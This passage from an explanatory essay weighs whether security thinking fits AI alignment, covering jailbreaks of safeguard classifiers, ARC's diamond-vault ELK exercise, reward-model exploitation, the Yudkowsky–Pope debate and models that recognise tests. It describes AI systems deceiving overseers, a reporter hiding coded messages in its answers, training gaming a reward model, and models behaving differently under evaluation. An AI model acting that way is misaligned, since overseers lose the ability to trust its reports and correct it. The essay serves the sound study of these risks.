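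A standard that discards every breakable safeguard would therefore undervalue this kind of protection. It would have rejected Anthropic's classifiers as soon as the experts broke one version, even though they needed substantial effort and special tools, which most people who want to misuse a model don't have.

The strict standard still guards against a serious mistake. A company that tests its safeguards only on old jailbreaks may conclude that the safeguards stop nearly everything, and then release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Such a mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform experts with PhDs at solving problems that come up in laboratory work.

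Measurements of effort can also mislead, because the first person to find a jailbreak can share it with everyone else. If an expert needs seven hours to find one and posts it online, the next thousand people each need only a few minutes. A company that runs its model on its own computers can respond by blocking the method. *Security Stress Test* points out that developers can't do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a jailbreak for such a model is public, copies people have already downloaded stay vulnerable, so a defense that took an expert seven hours to break may offer little protection.

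Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on their older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so it may not protect people when the safeguards fail.

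## How far the lessons carry over to AI alignment

A jailbreak needs a person who wants to misuse the model. Alignment researchers also worry that an advanced AI system could pursue something its developers never intended, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. An alignment proposal is a plan for preventing this. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can attack these proposals the way Carlini and Tramèr attacked image defenses. Some researchers instead look for a conceivable case in which a proposal fails. They disagree about whether computer security is a good guide to this work.

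### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains this kind of review with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery that its owner doesn't understand. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast people like best. People will like a plan that stops a thief, but they will also like one in which the thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera.

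The predictor can forecast that picture only if its calculations somehow represent the trick. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using those calculations. In builder-breaker review, one side (the builder) proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other (the breaker) describes a case in which the training would go wrong. The builder can argue that the case makes no sense, but otherwise has to propose something else. One exchange goes like this:

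1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy videos, in which people are sure what happened, and hopes it will also answer honestly about hard ones.
2. The breaker replies that the training could produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. People are right about the easy videos, so the human simulator scores as well as an honest reporter.
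3. The builder amends the proposal. A trusted person now operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels each video with what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. A viewer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the operator is equally likely to use any of the 100, a viewer who checks three will miss 97% of the tampering. The human simulator would copy these mistakes and score badly, so the amended proposal defeats the first counterexample.

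The breaker then imagines a reporter that still reasons as a person would, but patiently checks for all 100 weaknesses:

| What happens in the video | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Simulator that checks all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or tampering that anyone would notice | Right | Right | Right |
| The operator exploits one of the 100 weaknesses | Right | Usually wrong | Right |
| The AI tampers by a method that no person knows | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

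The training videos contain no examples of the last row, so the new simulator scores as well as the honest reporter. The builder next suggests using AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the world until they can recognize the unknown method too. The breaker answers that the assistants might need far more computing to explain this knowledge than the vault's AI needed to acquire it. Christiano and colleagues count that as a failure, because they want a solution that adds only slightly to the computing needed to train the AI.

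### A story in place of running code

When Carlini breaks an image defense, he can show the altered images and the code that made them. In AI alignment, a breaker only describes a scenario in which a proposed method would fail, and the scenario has to be possible but need not be likely. For example, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the AI and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of facts linked by probabilities. They expect any real AI to be messier, but a method that should work for every AI also has to work for this one.

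The breaker's story does have to meet certain conditions. The reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the AI must understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly.

Builders of alignment proposals face a stricter test than designers of image defenses. An image defense has to withstand every small change to the input of one existing network, while an alignment proposal has to work for every AI that a breaker can coherently describe. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method suited to AI of human ability could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to develop another. They also expect to make faster progress by reasoning about simple stories than by waiting for experiments. As a result, a breaker can defeat a proposal that would have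 worked for every AI anyone builds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relaxed this standard in early 2022, when it offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. ARC had a counterexample for every main type of proposal, including those that won prizes, so it graded proposals partly by how much the breaker had to assume.

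One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, because true information should be more useful than false. A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding a code in its wording. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so proposals it could defeat earned at most an honorable mention. Other entrants allowed only short answers that had to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to hide its code in claims that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that the reporter could do this, and gave these proposals prizes.

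Cryptographers do something similar when they lower a cipher's estimated security by a few bits without discarding it. But ARC had no unit like the number of computing steps. It admitted to making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Carlini's advice

In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini presented his own field as a warning. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, yet robust accuracy had plateaued. He found this especially worrying because the problem should have been easy to study. An attacker can find an image classifier's mistakes automatically by following the gradient, while people have to look for flaws in ordinary software one by one.

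Carlini showed that researchers could still make serious errors when testing their own defenses. One team, whose defense had been accepted at a leading security conference, tested it with an attack that *raised* the model's accuracy from 92% to 100% on a sample of pictures. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

His main advice was to choose a problem that does not contain the adversarial example problem. A plan that requires a neural network to be right on every input contains it, though one that tolerates some mistakes may not.

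He also explained why worst-case tests matter even without an attacker. If someone tries hard to make a model deceive its users and fails, the model is very unlikely to deceive them by chance. Ordinary tests give much less assurance. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, which would be 300,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

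This reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a successful attack doesn't show that a failure will happen by chance. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical program that accepts about 10^2400 different inputs and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Given a billion random inputs per second, it would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood it might find a bad input. The assurance from a failed attack also depends on the attacker's skill, as cryptographers learned from SIKE.

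### Safeguards that are themselves models

Many alignment proposals use one model to train or check another, which exposes them to the adversarial example problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, uses "main system" for the model that will act in the world and "helpers" for the models that train or check it. In one common method, a helper called a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers train the main system to earn high predicted ratings.

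Suppose the reward model gives top marks to one in every 10,000 terrible answers. Someone who reads a few answers at random will probably miss these mistakes. But if training tries a million terrible answers, about 100 will get top marks, and each high rating makes the system being trained more likely to give such an answer again. Training can exploit the reward model this way even if no person or AI intends it.

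FAR.AI's researchers rated several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. They describe the ratings as subjective:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the main system on a reward model's ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Use AI to help people judge the main system, for example through debates | Medium | High | High |
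| Train the main system to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Let an imitation of a person consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Use the helper only to inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is one of the safer approaches because training rewards the main system for matching examples, not for getting a high rating from a helper. Imitation also limits the system to roughly human ability.

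FAR.AI's researchers did not expect that making AI systems more capable would fix their vulnerability to attack. They had trained an attacker to play Go against KataGo, a superhuman program. The attacker won 97% of its games, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit, because their designers build them to beat opponents.

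In 2023 the researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. They counted it as solved if attackers could not cause a catastrophe in practice, even if a trader could still trick an AI into giving away an extra 10%. They preferred to work on "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which succeed even when the helper systems they rely on have exploitable flaws.

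Some models have since become much harder to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's own leaderboard shows. But training can test a reward model far more often than FAR.AI tested those models, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well a reward model would hold up.

### Relying on fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky's dialogue argues more generally for designs that don't depend on winning a contest with an attacker. It distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from "security mindset", which means removing assumptions that might be false.

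Suppose a website has to store its users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. An attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk will probably get both, and hiding more keys would not help much. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a hash of each password, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they type and compares it with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the design doesn't rely on keeping the file secret.

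Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to an AI that improves itself. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain much ability overnight while its programmers slept, he replied that its safety should not depend on that guess. The programmers could have the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until someone approved the change. If this worked as intended, the system would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He also thinks nobody should build an AI that searches for ways to hurt people and then rely on barriers to make the search fail.

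Security mindset in Yudkowsky's sense does not call for more attack papers. What he calls ordinary paranoia is close to "penetrate and patch". His example of security mindset, hashing passwords, is closer to Rust and CaMeL, which rule out a kind of failure by design. Yudkowsky accepts that extra layers of defense can help, but wants a main defense that is strong enough to work alone. Partial defenses have a better record in deployed systems than this view suggests. Imperfect classifiers have made jailbreaking much harder, while Digital canceled its VAX security kernel, an attempt at a strong main defense, for lack of customers.

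A sound design is also harder to find in a new field such as advanced AI. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, contrasts a simple internet system, whose builders can look up established practice and reuse well-tested software, with one so new that its builders have to invent their own.

### Pope's objection

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with security because he saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research is valuable or how hard it will be. Engineers can change neural networks in ways that would surprise a cryptographer, such as swapping neighboring layers with little harm, joining parts of different networks without retraining, or adding a skill by adding numbers to the weights. In a security system, small changes can be ruinous. For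 example, engineers add random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and adding them after hashing would make them nearly useless.

These examples show that networks tolerate many careless changes, but not that they tolerate changes chosen to do harm. Image classifiers can cope with random noise and still fail on changes of the same size chosen by an attacker. Pope also wrote that larger models are more robust, but in AISI's later tests, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

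Pope's main argument is stronger because it depends on whether an adversary chooses the changes. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training technique gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to make the technique fail more often. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution. The model isn't trying to jailbreak itself, although users who write jailbreaks are real adversaries.

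Pope also argues that good values don't require perfect robustness. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any decent person behave badly, but decent people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI could do the same.

Finally, Pope thinks security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children, the one case in which people already shape the values of an intelligent being. A reader replied that it helps in teaching clever, independent children. A good teacher chooses examples carefully so that pupils infer the intended rule rather than another that also fits. ARC's human simulator follows an unintended rule of this kind, which fits all the easy videos.

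### Where an adversary would come from

Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that security mindset would then be appropriate, but disagrees with supporters of the security comparison about how likely training is to produce such an AI. *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, whose author is sympathetic to the comparison, treats this as a legitimate question that supporters have not answered clearly enough.

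In a discussion of the essay, Pope wrote that researchers had already made enormous progress on building AI that doesn't exploit loopholes in its instructions, by starting with large models trained on a lot of text, which are better at inferring what people mean from a few examples. A reader replied that training has no hostile intent but does search for whatever scores well. The reader argued that most combinations of data and scoring rule would produce an AI with the wrong aims, so developers need security mindset to choose a good combination.

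The reward model example supports both sides in part. Training can find a helper's mistakes without an adversary, so the absence of hostile intent doesn't make the helper safe. But unlike a human attacker, training doesn't deliberately look for a way around each repair. The comparison with security is therefore a better fit for proposals that train the main system against a safeguard than for proposals that train it to imitate good examples.

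The two sides also recommend some of the same things. Pope wants methods that never create a hostile intelligence. *Useful does not mean secure* describes Yudkowsky's position similarly, as a rule never to build a powerful AI that works against its makers. The difference is that Yudkowsky considers this much harder than Pope does.

### No exact goal and no quick check

Carlini told the alignment researchers that he didn't know how to write an exact test for whether a model had explained how to build a bomb. Attackers use substitutes, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". A defense that stops the model from beginning that way might still let it give the instructions. Defining what it means for an AI to do what people intend is even harder.

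Without a definition, builders can't say exactly what they have achieved, and breakers can't prove that a proposal has failed. ARC dealt with this by considering only unmistakable failures, such as a reporter that says the diamond is in the room when the predictor's forecast depends on a fake. This leaves out borderline cases, but it lets builders and breakers settle whether a proposal has failed.

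Defenses for language models are also slower to check. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he doubted that anyone could do this for a language model. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, since text has far fewer possible inputs, but he was more worried that nobody would know whether a defense had succeeded.

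Both differences suggest that alignment researchers will publish more mistaken claims than image researchers did, unless they review each other's work more carefully. They don't show that alignment itself is harder to achieve, because a method can work even if nobody knows how to verify it.

### Whether there is a second chance

Most software customers survive an attack, and the software's maker can usually repair the flaw afterward. ARC fears that the first serious failure of a very capable AI could be impossible to repair. If so, Pope's 99% success rate may not be enough. If developers train 20 very capable systems with a technique that fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is about 18%. If the developers also have a test that catches nine in ten failures before release, the chance of releasing a misaligned system falls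 to about 2%.

The possibility of an irreversible failure is a strong reason to attack proposals before anyone relies on them, as cryptographers did with the AES candidates. It is also a reason not to rely on the attack-and-patch cycle. But it doesn't justify discarding every imperfect safeguard, since an imperfect test reduced the risk ninefold in this example. The test has to catch failures that the training technique misses, and a capable AI might be able to mislead it.

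### What developers control

Unlike defenders in computer security, who can't choose their attackers, AI developers choose what a system learns from and how training scores it. They can also read all its weights, run it thousands of times and go back to an earlier version. Pope argues that developers who can work directly on a system's internals control it much better than they could from outside, even if they don't understand how it works.

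Critics reply that developers can read and change an AI's weights but still can't decide what it thinks about. In ARC's vault example, the owner has full access to the predictor and the reporter but can't tell whether the reporter is honest.

Developers can also restrict what the main system learns about its helpers. It might know only the general method, or it might also be able to query a helper or have a copy of the helper's weights. The less access it has, the harder it is to find an exploit. FAR.AI's researchers warn against relying on secrecy, because people have often fooled models without seeing inside them. Even so, this difference favors the optimists, because defenders in computer security can't control what their attackers learn and practice.

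### Systems that may recognize a test

A lock works the same way for a locksmith as for a burglar, but some AI models change their behavior when tested, and their output often mentions that they seem to be in a test. The fear is that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) describe a study at OpenAI of how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the models that most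 often stated a wrong purpose.

Tests are therefore a less reliable guide to real behavior. Some published failures might never happen in use, and a model that passes could still misbehave elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Researchers could make a published test more informative by also reporting how the model seemed to interpret the test's purpose.

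### Demonstrations and admitted doubts

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends that alignment researchers adopt the hacker rule that anyone claiming an attack should either show a proof of concept (POC), meaning a working demonstration, or get out (GTFO). The essay warns that people get too much credit for vague predictions of trouble, because listeners remember the few that come true and forget the rest.

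The essay imagines a critic in the 1980s who warns a programmer that C is dangerous. In the first version, the critic doesn't demonstrate an attack, and the two agree on a defense against one that would not have worked. In the second, the programmer insists on seeing an attack. The critic spends eight weeks building one, finds that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a working buffer overflow. They then make the stack non-executable, though the essay concedes that attackers will get around this too. The demonstration corrected a false belief, but it led to a mitigation instead of a safer language, much as real attacks did for decades.

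*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* applies the rule to people who predict disaster. It argues that researchers had demonstrated almost none of the predicted failures, and those few only in toy systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a leading book on AI catastrophe relies on vague theory and parables. They are hardly neutral, since they were answering critics of their own work who say it will destroy the world. But their title does name a real problem, which Herley had found in password advice. If only a catastrophe could settle whether a warning is right, researchers have no safe way to test it.

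The complaint about missing demonstrations has become weaker. AISI mentions recent incidents, including one during its own testing, in which AI systems did not behave as their developers intended. These incidents don't prove the most extreme predictions, but they happened outside toy examples.

The hackers' rule also can't apply literally to the worst failures. A reader of the essay pointed out that nobody should want a working example of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested "POC || admit you're unsure" instead. A breaker could follow this version by saying which parts of a counterexample an experiment has shown and which are only possible.

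### Reviewing a partial success

People who accept the comparison with security want a proposal to survive a determined attacker, while Pope's argument supports crediting methods that reliably produce good behavior when nobody is trying to defeat them. Reviewers could accept both kinds of work if each proposal stated its threat model. For a proposal that uses a helper, the threat model would include what the main system knows about the helper, how many attempts it gets and whether training rewards it for exploiting mistakes.

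Breakers could also say which part of a proposal survives. In ARC's second round, the builder's strongest claim was that a reporter trained on the operator's labels would answer honestly about everything. The counterexample refutes this claim, but the bad reporter in it still detects tampering through any of the 100 weaknesses people could think of. A reviewer who simply called the proposal broken would leave out this result, which might be useful to someone guarding a vault against human thieves.

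Rando and colleagues' distinction between exposing real dangers and advancing the science would help here too. Someone who claims a method will work for AI of any ability should have to answer every coherent counterexample, because the claim covers all of them. Someone who claims a safeguard makes a current model safer should have to show how much effort the best known attack takes and how often the safeguard hinders ordinary users. Christiano and colleagues used the stricter standard for their own research, but they also thought that even some of the simplest approaches to their problem could contribute to a practical attempt to align AI.
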